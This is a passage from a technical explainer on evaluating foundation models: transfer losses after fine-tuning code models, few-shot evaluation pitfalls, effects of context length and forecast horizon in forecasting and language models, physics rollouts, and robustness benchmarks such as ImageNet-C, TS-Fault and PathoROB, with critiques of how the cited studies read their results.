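They suspect that the architecture can't hold all of these skills at once, though they admit that longer or different training might help. However, when they fine-tuned the model on four kinds of trend together, its bias on exponential series fell by 26 per cent and it remained good at the other three. The limit may therefore be less strict than they suspect, and including the old skills in the new training data may avoid some of the loss.

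Language models that write code show a similar pattern. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven models that other developers had fine-tuned for tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real reported bugs. The fine-tuning had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points. Almost half of the benchmark's bugs come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, so the researchers made three new tests from Django's code. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

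| Test | Better than before fine-tuning | Worse | Range of changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a missing function | 6 | 1 | −47.1 to 4.7 |
| Complete a half-written function | 1 | 6 | −48.8 to 0.8 |
| Find and repair a broken function | 1 | 6 | −33.4 to 4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −8.5 to 2.1 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | |

The 18 losses and 10 gains suggest mild general harm, but the effect varied by task. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing a missing function, and six got worse at completing or repairing one. Many changes are too small to interpret, since each model had one attempt per problem and a one-point change on the Django tests amounts to fewer than four problems.

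The largest losses come from two models that sometimes ignored the instructions on how to answer. Without them, there are 11 losses and 9 gains. The results are therefore better evidence that skill on SWE-bench didn't transfer than that fine-tuning destroyed other skills. An evaluator can separate these explanations by reporting the number of answers in the wrong format beside the score.

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each Django task. The percentage-point changes for the larger one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, form another transfer matrix.

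| Fine-tuned on | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completing | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repairing | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

Every fine-tuned version improved on the task it was trained for, and most got worse on the others. A developer who tested only the trained task would have seen a gain of 14.5 points from the completion data and missed the loss of 22.8 points on repairs. Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests that the original model passed after any fine-tuning.

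### Common errors in few-shot tests

Someone who trains on two labelled clips but chooses the settings on a hundred others has used 102 labels. Wu used validation clips, of which CryClass has 125, to choose the strength of the classifier's regularisation, which limits how closely it fits the training data. If the smallest budgets used the full validation set, the "one-example" result also depended on all of the validation labels. The evaluator should either count validation examples towards the budget or fix the settings beforehand on other datasets.

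Relying on one draw or one seed can mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' six-hour test, the slowdown of the version trained from scratch ranged from 36.7 to 124.5 across three seeds. The pretrained version's was 35.9, so someone who had run only the best seed would have concluded that pretraining hardly helped. Wu's first learning curves used one fixed draw per budget, according to the paper. With ten examples per class, they showed fine-tuning only 0.04 behind extra pretraining, but the gap was about 0.12 over repeated draws.

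Comparing a pretrained model with weak baselines can exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that the pretrained version's slowdown of 22.8 after one day of data is far below the 94.8 from users' own estimates and the 56.6 from a rule based on each user's past jobs. But another rule in their paper, which averages a user's last two running times and needs no training, scored 24.3, about the same as the pretrained model. In Wu's study, the classifier on acoustic measurements scored 0.816 with all the CryClass training data. Fine-tuned wav2vec2 scored 0.792 in one table and 0.822 in another, so it isn't clear that the pretrained model added anything.

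The from-scratch baseline should match the pretrained model's size and design, as in the physics benchmark. This baseline may be weak when there are only a few examples, though, because a large model tends to memorise them. A second baseline should therefore be the best model of any size that can be trained on the target data alone.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues used a very small model, DLinear, which has 840 parameters and trains in minutes on an ordinary processor. They forecast the flow of the Delaware River from its past flow and from readings at a second station 100 miles away. Changes in water level show up at the two stations about 14 hours apart. Chronos-2 had a lower error than DLinear without the second station (7.16 against 8.82), but the two were almost equal once it was included (6.74 for Chronos-2 and 6.69 for DLinear). A comparison that left out either the second station or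 the small model would have made pretraining look more valuable than it was for this river.

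## Varying the context length and the forecast horizon

Adding examples or giving a model more input can help it with new data. The context length is the amount of input a model receives before it answers, such as the last 500 hours of electricity demand or a 200-page contract. A forecasting model's horizon is how far ahead it predicts.

Developers usually state the longest input a model accepts, which depends on its design and the available memory, but finding the longest input it uses well requires testing. For a forecasting model, this is the length beyond which more history no longer lowers the error. For a language model, it is the longest input at which the score stays above a chosen minimum. This is often much shorter than the accepted length, because the model may have been trained on few long inputs and longer inputs contain more irrelevant material. Extra input takes more computing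 time even when it doesn't improve the results.

### Changing one length at a time

As with the factors in a grid, an evaluator should change only one of the two lengths at a time.

1. Choose the longest context to be tested, and keep only the targets that have at least that much history before them.
2. Forecast these same targets at every context length, removing the oldest values first, and plot the error against the length.
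3. For the horizon, fix the context length and keep only the starting times that leave room for the longest horizon.
4. Forecast the full horizon from each starting time and plot the error at every step ahead. An average over the whole horizon hides how bad the last steps are.

If both lengths grow together, the benefit of the extra history can hide the harm from the longer horizon.

Less obviously, changing the context length can change the set of test windows. Suppose a model's error is 10 per cent on the first 38 targets in a recording and 20 per cent on the other 83, regardless of context length. With a short context, all 121 targets have enough history before them to be included, and the average error is 17 per cent. With a long context, the first 38 are excluded, and the average over the rest is 20 per cent. The error curve rises with context length even though the extra history made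 none of the forecasts worse.

### Six zero-shot forecasters on three series

The window counts in this example come from *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026). The study compared Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai-2.0, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto with three simple statistical methods and a PatchTST model trained on the target data. The test data were vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction (one per second for about two hours), Poland's hourly electricity load over 17 months, and daily prices since 1993 of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The first two datasets were collected recently, but the fund's prices have been public for decades, so the models may have trained on them.

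The error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{2\,|y_h-\hat y_h|}{|y_h|+|\hat y_h|} ,$$

which runs from 0 to 200 per cent. In the fixed-horizon test, the models always forecast 60 seconds of traffic, 24 hours of electricity load or five days of prices.

| Data and model | Shortest input | Error | Longest input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
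| Traffic, TimesFM | 180 | 36% | 2,460 | 22.5% |
| Traffic, PatchTST | 180 | 31.5% | 2,460 | 52% |
| Electricity, Chronos-2 | 120 | 6.7% | 624 | 4.4% |
| Share prices, TiRex | 25 | 1.40% | 509 | 1.26% |
| Share prices, running average | 25 | 2.50% | 509 | 14.83% |

More context helped most on electricity, where the shortest input covers only five days, less than a full weekly cycle, and the longest covers 26 days. On share prices, TiRex stayed stable and improved slightly. The running average became much worse because an average over a longer period lags further behind a rising price.

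On traffic data, the ranking of the two models depends on the input length. PatchTST beats TimesFM at 180 steps, but at 2,460 steps its error is more than twice TimesFM's. TimesFM's error falls to 21 per cent at 1,260 steps and then rises slightly, and Michael and colleagues suggest that too much history can add noise.

The small rise could also come from a change in the test windows. With $N$ observations, a context setting $C$ and a horizon $H$, their procedure produces

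$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-C-2H}{H}\right\rfloor+1$$

windows. The pretrained models receive $C+H$ steps, which is the input length in the table. For the 7,478 traffic counts, this gives 121 windows at 180 steps, 103 at 1,260 and 83 at 2,460. If all windows count equally, TimesFM's whole rise would be an artefact if its average error on the 20 windows lost after 1,260 steps had been about 15 per cent.

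PatchTST's increase is too large for this explanation. Even if its error on the 38 lost windows had been zero, an average of 52 per cent on the other 83 would give 36 per cent overall, above the reported 31.5. The longer context must therefore have made its forecasts worse. But Michael and colleagues deliberately used a very small PatchTST, with one layer and one attention head, to match the speed of the pretrained models. They also trained it on the stretch just before each forecast, so a longer context gave it more inputs to fit but no more values to learn from. The result suggests that long inputs can harm the forecasts of small networks with little training data, but it doesn't show that every model trained on the target data fails with long inputs.

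The 83 windows that qualify at the longest input length also qualify at every shorter length. Using only these windows at every length would have removed the doubt about TimesFM.

### Longer horizons and the intervals around the forecasts

Michael and colleagues also kept the context setting fixed and lengthened the horizon. On traffic, Chronos-2's error was 17 per cent at 10 seconds and 28 per cent at 1,800 seconds, where ARIMA's error exceeded 65 per cent. On share prices, the pretrained models had no advantage one day ahead, when the error was 0.79 per cent for a random walk with drift and 0.80 per cent for TiRex. At 252 days, TiRex's error was 8.34 per cent and ARIMA's was 9.68 per cent.

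However, this test changed the context length along with the forecast horizon. Because the pretrained models receive $C+H$ steps, their traffic input grew from 910 steps at the shortest horizon to 2,700 at the longest. The number of windows fell from 656 to 2. Starting a forecast every minute with a fixed input of 900 steps would have allowed 80 starting times that left room for every horizon, although the forecasts would have overlapped.

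The models' prediction intervals often failed at long horizons. Each interval should contain 80 per cent of the outcomes, leaving 20 per cent outside. On traffic, about 20 per cent fell outside the TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 intervals at 10 seconds, but 93 and 76 per cent did at 1,800 seconds (reported as gaps of 0.73 and 0.56 from the expected share). The 1,800-second figures come from just two half-hour windows.

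Toto's gap on the same test was 0.07, and Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed below 0.06 at every horizon. On electricity, TiRex's gap was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all tests, and a longer context reduced Chronos-2's gap from 0.17 to 0.04. On share prices, Sundial and PatchTST had gaps above 0.50. Michael and colleagues describe gaps this large as missing half of the price movements, but by their definition it means missing more than 70 per cent.

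They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accurate forecasts and reliable intervals. But Chronos-2 is a counterexample, since it had the most stable error on long traffic forecasts and some of the best intervals. They also attribute TiRex's reliability to its recurrent design, which updates an internal memory step by step. But TiRex is the only pretrained recurrent model in the study, so its training could be the reason instead.

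### When a trained model is the better choice

In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the targets the same at every context length. They used 1,290 series of traffic to the computer services of Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, some recorded every ten minutes and others hourly. They tested three pretrained models without training them on these data, and trained five other neural networks on the data separately for each combination of context length and horizon. The table shows the mean absolute error.

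| Context length | Pretrained models | Models trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.455 | 0.343 |
| 576 steps | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 steps | 0.245 | 0.299 |

With 96 steps, the trained models' error is 25 per cent lower than the pretrained models', but with 1,024 steps the pretrained models' error is 18 per cent lower. Xue and colleagues give the second figure as 22 per cent because they divide the difference by the smaller error, although they divide by the larger error for the first figure.

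They attribute the pretrained models' improvement to an ability to recognise recurring patterns in a long history. A simpler explanation for much of it is probably that the longer input includes full daily cycles. For the ten-minute series, which make up 60 per cent of the benchmark, 96 steps cover only 16 hours, while 576 steps cover four days. A trained model has already learned the daily cycle from its training data, but a pretrained model has to get it from the input.

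The choice of lengths also decides the overall winner. Averaged over all three lengths, the trained models lead 0.312 to 0.319, a difference that is not statistically significant. They lead only because one of the lengths is very short. For someone with a week of history, the last row is more useful than this average.

Errors at different horizons show less of a difference between the two groups.

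| Model | Type | 48 steps | 288 steps | 512 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained | 0.237 | 0.283 | 0.317 | 34% |
| PatchTST | Trained | 0.252 | 0.300 | 0.344 | 37% |
| DLinear | Trained | 0.345 | 0.367 | 0.396 | 15% |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.358 | 37% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.271 | 0.329 | 0.358 | 32% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 0.276 | 0.331 | 0.361 | 31% |

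Xue and colleagues conclude that error grows less over long horizons for the trained models, by 15 to 34 per cent, than for the foundation models, by 31 to 37 per cent. But their table shows a 37 per cent increase for PatchTST, a trained model, so the ranges overlap. DLinear has the smallest increase but the highest error of the eight neural models at every horizon.

These figures average over the three context lengths, so in a third of the tests the pretrained models had to forecast up to 512 steps from only 96. The trained models' lead at long horizons may disappear with a longer input, but checking this would require a table that splits the results by both context length and horizon. The test windows also change with the horizon. The paper gives two different lengths for the test data. For the ten-minute series at the longest horizon, these imply either 79 or 2,801 windows per series.

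### Usable context in language models

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading language models now accept up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Early tests of long input hid one fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model to find it. RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks, such as counting the most frequent words, and let the evaluator set any input length. According to Qin and colleagues, RULER showed that the usable length of most models rarely exceeded half the advertised length.

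A model can often find a needle by matching words in the question with words in the text. NoLiMa (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, removed this shortcut by using questions that share as few words as possible with the needle. For example, the question might be "Who has been to Norway?" when the only relevant sentence in the text is "Maria once worked in Oslo."

Length and the search for a passage don't explain all failures on long input. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) points out that many benchmarks combine complex tasks, retrieval and long input, so they can't isolate the effect of length. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, kept their artificial texts near 128,000 tokens and varied the task. In one version, the model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in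 a long list. A harder version added eight decoys, each with one pair of words out of order.

Models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse when they had to compare neighbouring words than when they could check each word separately. In another test, Jain and Velingker asked for all matching sequences instead of one. The list contained only one match, so the correct answer was the same, but most models became much less accurate, while Opus 4.6 improved considerably. Jain and Velingker capped most answers at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off some models' reasoning.

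Qin and colleagues measured three properties of questions about real documents. Let a document have $L$ tokens, let the passages needed for the answer contain $S$ of them, and let $D$ be the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last. Then

$$\text{scope}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{dispersion}=\frac{D-S}{L-S} .$$

Two 500-token passages in a document of 100,000 tokens have a scope of 1 per cent wherever they are. Their dispersion is about 0.02 if together they span 2,500 tokens, and 0.80 if they span 80,500. The third property, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Looking up the release years of two films and comparing them has a depth of two, because the lookups don't depend on each other.

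One study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. As documents got longer, scores fell sharply when the evidence was widely dispersed but stayed fairly stable when it was in one place. Questions with moderately high values on all three properties were harder than questions with an extreme value on one.

However, each factor has only a small separate association with the score. Within a task, the predicted score was 1.7 percentage points lower at the upper quartile of length than at the lower quartile. The corresponding drops were 2.1 points for scope, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.6 for depth. The estimate for depth is uncertain because the two models that Qin and colleagues used to measure depth agreed on only 66 per cent of the questions. Longer documents also came with different questions, so these associations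 do not show the effect of lengthening an input.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, because it used the same mathematics problems with and without a long added text. With the added text, four models' scores on olympiad problems fell by 9 to 15 per cent, and the models wrote up to 74 per cent fewer reasoning tokens. Part of the loss on long inputs may therefore come from less reasoning rather than a failure to find information. In *CL-bench* (2026), a higher reasoning setting often made little difference on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens and helped more models on longer ones. An evaluator should keep the reasoning setting constant when varying the input length, or draw a separate curve for each setting.

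The measured effect of context length can also depend on other settings. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models, most of them now old, when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. These results use the best hardware and temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) for each model at each length, so a user who keeps the same settings at both lengths may see a different drop.

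An evaluator can test whether a model struggles to find the relevant passages or to reason about them by giving it only those passages and then the whole document. A wrong answer from the passages alone suggests a problem with reasoning. If the answer is right with the passages alone but wrong with the whole document, that suggests the extra text is the problem. Moving the passages closer together then shows whether the model failed because they were spread out.

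### Long rollouts of physics models

A physics model usually makes a long forecast by rollout, feeding its own predictions back in as input. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a foundation model's advantage remains after many such steps. They fine-tuned the foundation models DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus on small numbers of simulated runs and trained two other networks, FNO and DeepONet, from scratch on the same numbers.

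Their main error measure divides the root mean squared error by the standard deviation of the true field:

$$\text{VRMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }(\hat y-y)^2}{\text{variance of }y}} .$$

Predicting the field's own average everywhere would score about 1. The short horizon covers frames 10 to 20 of each run, and the full horizon covers frames 10 to 100, or 10 to 55 for one dataset. Both horizons use the same trained model and the same runs, so only the horizon changes.

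Each cell is one dataset with one number of training runs. At least one foundation model beat both scratch models in 26 of 30 cells at the short horizon and in 21 of 24 at the full horizon, for which one dataset was too short. This comparison favours the foundation models because it compares the best of four foundation models with the best of two scratch models. If all six were equally good, a foundation model would still come first in about 20 of the 30 cells and 16 of the 24.

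The published errors also show how often each foundation model beat both scratch models in the 24 cells with two horizons.

| Model | Short horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Walrus | 22 | 21 |
| GPhyT | 21 | 6 |
| DPOT | 18 | 12 |
| Poseidon | 16 | 11 |

Walrus accounts for all 21 wins at the full horizon. The foundation models as a group therefore keep their advantage, but GPhyT loses most of its own. On flow past a cylinder with 64 training runs, GPhyT's short-horizon error was 0.0054, close to FNO's 0.0043. Over the full horizon, GPhyT's error was 0.69 and FNO's was 0.015.

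The error was higher over the full horizon than over the short horizon in 140 of the 144 combinations of a model and a cell, and the median increase was a factor of 2.04. The number of combinations with an error below 1 fell from 104 to 53. Twelve full rollouts had errors above 10. One of these, from GPhyT, had an error of 0.52 over the short horizon and more than a trillion over the full horizon.

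A model can beat its competitors and still be too inaccurate to use, because the acceptable error depends on the user's task. Of the 21 cells that a foundation model won at the full horizon, 17 had a best error below 1, but only two had a best error below 0.1. An engineer who needs an error below 0.1 could use a foundation model in those two cells, both for a system of reacting chemicals. A model can also lose a comparison and still be accurate enough, as GPhyT probably was for short forecasts of the cylinder flow.

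Error growth can't replace either comparison, for the same reason as with RolloutAmplification. Walrus had the lowest full-horizon error in 16 of 24 cells, although its median error growth was 2.70, above the overall median. VICON, a pretrained model that Park and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, had a median error growth of only 1.38, but its short-horizon errors were already between 0.77 and 0.99.

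How developers choose which saved version of a model to keep may also matter. For five of the six trained models, Park and colleagues kept the version with the lowest one-step error. For Walrus, they followed its standard procedure and chose by the error over several rollout steps. This could help explain why Walrus keeps its lead, but Walrus is also the largest model, and its pretraining data differ from the others'. Testing this would require choosing versions of the same model both ways and comparing their full rollouts.

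## Measuring robustness to corrupted input

A model can also lose accuracy because part of its input is wrong. Sensors freeze, connections drop readings, and two scanners can record the same tissue in different colours. A robustness test corrupts the input on purpose and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

1. Choose corruptions that occur where people will use the model. For tissue images, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, first select reference staining conditions and then shift the colours of the test images towards them, so a drop in accuracy corresponds to a measured change in the stain.
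2. Grade the severity in units that a user would recognise, such as 5, 10 or 20 per cent of readings missing.
3. Damage only the input and score the model against the true outcome. Use the same test cases with and without the damage, and give every model the same damaged copies.
4. Report the clean error $E_0$, the error $E_{c,s}$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and both ways of comparing them:

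$$\Delta_{c,s}=E_{c,s}-E_0,\qquad r_{c,s}=\frac{E_{c,s}}{E_0} .$$

A model can have a high ratio merely because its clean error is small, as with ShiftDamage in the physics benchmark, so an evaluator should never report the ratio alone.

### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Most tests of this kind follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The corruptions include random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

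Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} ,$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\text{CE}^f_c$ over the 15 corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each model's clean error:

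$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)} .$$

Its average over the corruptions is the relative mCE.

The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose blur raises AlexNet's error from 40 to 80 per cent and a newer model's from 20 to 64 per cent. The newer model's corruption error is 64/80 = 0.80, so it classifies blurred images better than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 44/40 = 1.10, so it loses more accuracy to blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real models, where the relative score hardly changed from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets.

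Later benchmarks have mostly extended ImageNet-C rather than replaced it. *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) adds ten corruptions unlike the original ones, because training on distortions similar to those in the test can raise a model's score without making it robust to others. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses scene depth to make effects such as fog and blur more realistic.

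### Structural faults in time series

Errors from a broken sensor begin at some point, follow a pattern over time and affect other readings, so independent noise imitates them poorly. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that tests forecasting models on four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What happens to the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | One series has a spike, burst or brief shift, which also moves or stretches in time | A sensor saturates and a buffer delays its readings |
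| Fracture | Related series react to a shared event with the wrong timing, strength or direction | Assets that usually rise together move apart |
| Regime | The trend, season and volatility change, and blocks of readings go missing around the change | A power grid enters emergency operation |
| Cascade | One sensor's error spreads to related series, which then lose readings too | An upstream sensor drifts |

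They place each fault where it is likely to do harm. A scoring rule gives higher scores to stretches of the input that contain a change of behaviour, lie near the peak of a cycle, vary a lot, or strongly affect a reference model's forecast when hidden from it. The results therefore apply to badly timed faults rather than to faults at random moments.

The six datasets cover electricity transformers, electricity load and weather. Each model forecasts the next 96 steps from 336 past steps, once with clean input and once with damaged input, and both forecasts are compared with the same clean target. The six datasets, four faults and five severities give 120 combinations, each with 20 pairs of inputs. The 21 models include three foundation models (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM), all used zero-shot. The other 18 range from simple statistical rules to neural networks trained on each dataset.

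The table gives the mean squared error and, in the last two columns, the median percentage increase in error under shock and regime faults.

| Model | Clean error | Faulted error | Difference | Ratio | Shock | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 162.2 | 555 | 8% | 87,200% |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 165.0 | 513 | 3% | 69,000% |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 152.4 | 366 | 2% | 45,800% |
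| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 263 | 13% | 37,300% |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 55 | 6% | 15,300% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 128.3 | 106 | 0% | 27,400% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0% | 9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile, but the claim about clean data is too strong. By squared error, the most accurate of the 21 models is N-BEATS, a network trained on each dataset. Among the foundation models, TimesFM ranks second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th.

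The foundation models are fragile only under some faults. Shocks raised their median error by 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for PatchTST, and fractures hardly affected any model. The ranking of models under these two faults was almost the same as on clean data, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. Under regime and cascade faults, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.06, so accuracy on clean data did not help in choosing a model under those faults.

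### Does the result depend on the ratio?

In the table, TimesFM's error on faulted input is 315 times its error on clean input. The published ratio is 555 because Zhao and colleagues calculate a ratio for each of the six datasets and average them. TimesFM's ratios are 334, 202, 298, 258, 2,090 and 148. The 2,090 comes from the electricity load dataset and makes up 63 per cent of the sum.

That figure is so large mainly because TimesFM forecasts the clean load very well. Its clean error was about 0.10, compared with about 2.0 for the rule that repeats the last value. With faults, TimesFM's error was 214 and the rule's was 171. TimesFM's faulted error was therefore only 25 per cent higher, but its ratio of faulted to clean error was 24 times as high.

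Without this dataset, the average ratios fall to 248 for TimesFM, 231 for Chronos and 188 for Moirai. These are still the highest of any model; the next is 147, for NLinear, a small linear model. The foundation models also had the largest absolute increases in error; no other model's rose by more than 128.3. By ImageNet-C's method, with the last-value rule in place of AlexNet, the foundation models' errors rose 1.19 to 1.29 times as much as the rule's. They therefore did perform poorly on this benchmark, but their results were much less extreme than a ratio of 555 suggests.

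The study's broader claim, that models with better clean accuracy are less robust, depends on measuring the increase in error as a percentage. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness, measured by the median percentage increase in error. Ranking the same models by their absolute increase gives a correlation of about 0.04. The simple statistical methods explain much of the change, because they are inaccurate on clean data and their absolute increases are larger than those of any other group except the foundation models.

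Half of the 120 combinations involve shocks or fractures, which do almost no harm, and half involve regime or cascade faults, which often multiply the error by more than ten. The median is a poor summary because it falls near the boundary between these halves and represents neither. The study's median-based ranking ranks the last-value rule as the fourth most robust model, even though regime faults typically raise its error by 27,400 per cent. Moirai is tenth, Chronos 17th and TimesFM 18th, so the foundation models are not the worst.

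Counting severe failures also puts the foundation models closer to the others. Zhao and colleagues call a tenfold increase in error catastrophic. TimesFM had such an increase in 53 combinations. Chronos and Moirai each had one in 52, as did each of three recent networks trained on the target data.

### How realistic are the faults?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they based the faults on descriptions of real failures, not on incident records. The size of the errors suggests that many of the faults are extreme. Researchers usually scale these datasets to a standard deviation of 1, and the clean errors fit that convention. On that scale, a squared error of 129.5 for the last-value rule means that the last reading was typically about 11 standard deviations from the true future value. Even at the mildest severity, the figure is about 3.5, averaged over all four faults. A simple check for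 impossible readings would catch many of these values before they reached a model, but the benchmark does not filter them.

Scoring against the clean target causes a more basic problem for the regime fault. When a power grid enters emergency operation, future demand follows the new pattern. In the benchmark, the input switches to a new trend and seasonal pattern, but the target continues the old ones. A model that extends the new pattern gets a very large error, while one that ignores its recent input does well. The test is fair if the change exists only in the recorded values, as with a drifting sensor, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a real change of regime.

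This may also explain why the errors of the LSTM and the GRU, two older recurrent networks, hardly rose. On data with a standard deviation of 1, a model that always forecasts the average would have an error of about 1 with or without faults, and so a perfect ratio of 1. The LSTM's error on clean input, 0.733, is closer to 1 than TimesFM's 0.516. The LSTM may be stable partly because it uses recent values less, which makes its forecasts worse when the input is good.

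The foundation models in the study have newer versions, including Chronos-2, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5. We won't know whether these have the same weaknesses until someone repeats the test on them. A useful repetition would add a basic filter for impossible values and include milder faults.

### Random noise and a change in the ranking

In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) present a forecasting model that learns to predict an internal description of the future as well as the future values. They expected this to make the model less sensitive to noise. In a simpler test, they compared it with two of the newer models, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0, on all 97 settings of GIFT-Eval.

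One test added random noise to every past value, with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 times that of the series. In another, each value had up to a 20 per cent chance of receiving a spike eight standard deviations high. The table shows the CRPS relative to the seasonal naive rule, and lower is better.

| Damage to the input | EIDOS | Chronos-2 | Moirai-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.481 | 0.515 |
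| Noise, 0.4 | 0.621 | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Noise, 0.6 | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.724 |
| Noise, 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.797 |
| Spikes, 10% of values | 0.679 | 0.635 | 0.755 |
| Spikes, 15% of values | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.910 |
| Spikes, 20% of values | 0.925 | 0.986 | 1.074 |

Chronos-2 is 12 per cent better on clean input, and EIDOS is ahead only at the highest noise level, by less than 1 per cent. If the errors change steadily between the tested levels, the two models have equal error at a noise level of about 0.75. Few users would want a forecast from data that noisy, so Chronos-2 is the better choice for most users. With spikes, the models tie at a spike level of 15 per cent, and EIDOS is 6 per cent better at a spike level of 20 per cent.

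EIDOS loses less accuracy than the other models as noise increases. At the highest noise level, its error is 1.32 times its clean error, against 1.51 for Chronos-2, and its absolute increase is also smaller (0.173 against 0.244). But Chronos-2 has the lower absolute error on clean input and over most of the noise range. Zhou and colleagues plot the ratios in the main text and report the absolute errors only in an appendix.

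They also tested their own model, using noise types they chose and one random seed. To attribute the robustness to the training method, they would need to run the noise test on the same network trained without that method. They trained such a network but report its accuracy only on clean data.

### Hospital signatures in tissue images

In medicine, the damage often comes from ordinary differences between laboratories, and no undamaged version of an image exists. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and examine them for signs of disease. A pathology foundation model turns a digital image of a slice into a list of numbers, called features, and a hospital can train a small classifier on these features to detect cancer. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) names tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to the disease.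 Together, they make each hospital's images recognisable.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) introduced the benchmark PathoROB to measure how strongly models pick up such signatures. It has three datasets, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

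The benchmark's robustness index compares each image with the $k$ images whose features are most similar, leaving out those from the same physical unit, such as the same patient's tissue. Let $SO_i$ be the number of these neighbours that have the same biological class as image $i$ but come from another centre. Let $OS_i$ be the number that have another class but come from the same centre. The index is

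$$RI=\frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i(SO_i+OS_i)} .$$

Neighbours that match the image in both biology and hospital, or in neither, are left out because they don't show which of the two the model relied on. If a tumour image has four neighbours showing the same type of tumour from other hospitals and two showing healthy tissue from its own hospital, it contributes 4 out of 6. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours match in biology, and an index below 0.5 means that more of them match in hospital than in biology.

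The result depends on $k$. The benchmark finds the $k$ at which each model best recognises biological classes, then uses the median of these values for all models (*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, 2026). This puts every model on the same scale, though the median may suit some models better than others.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in an earlier version of the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877. In the worst model, slightly more than half of the informative neighbours matched the hospital instead of the tissue, and in the best, about one in eight did. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

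### How a signature causes wrong diagnoses

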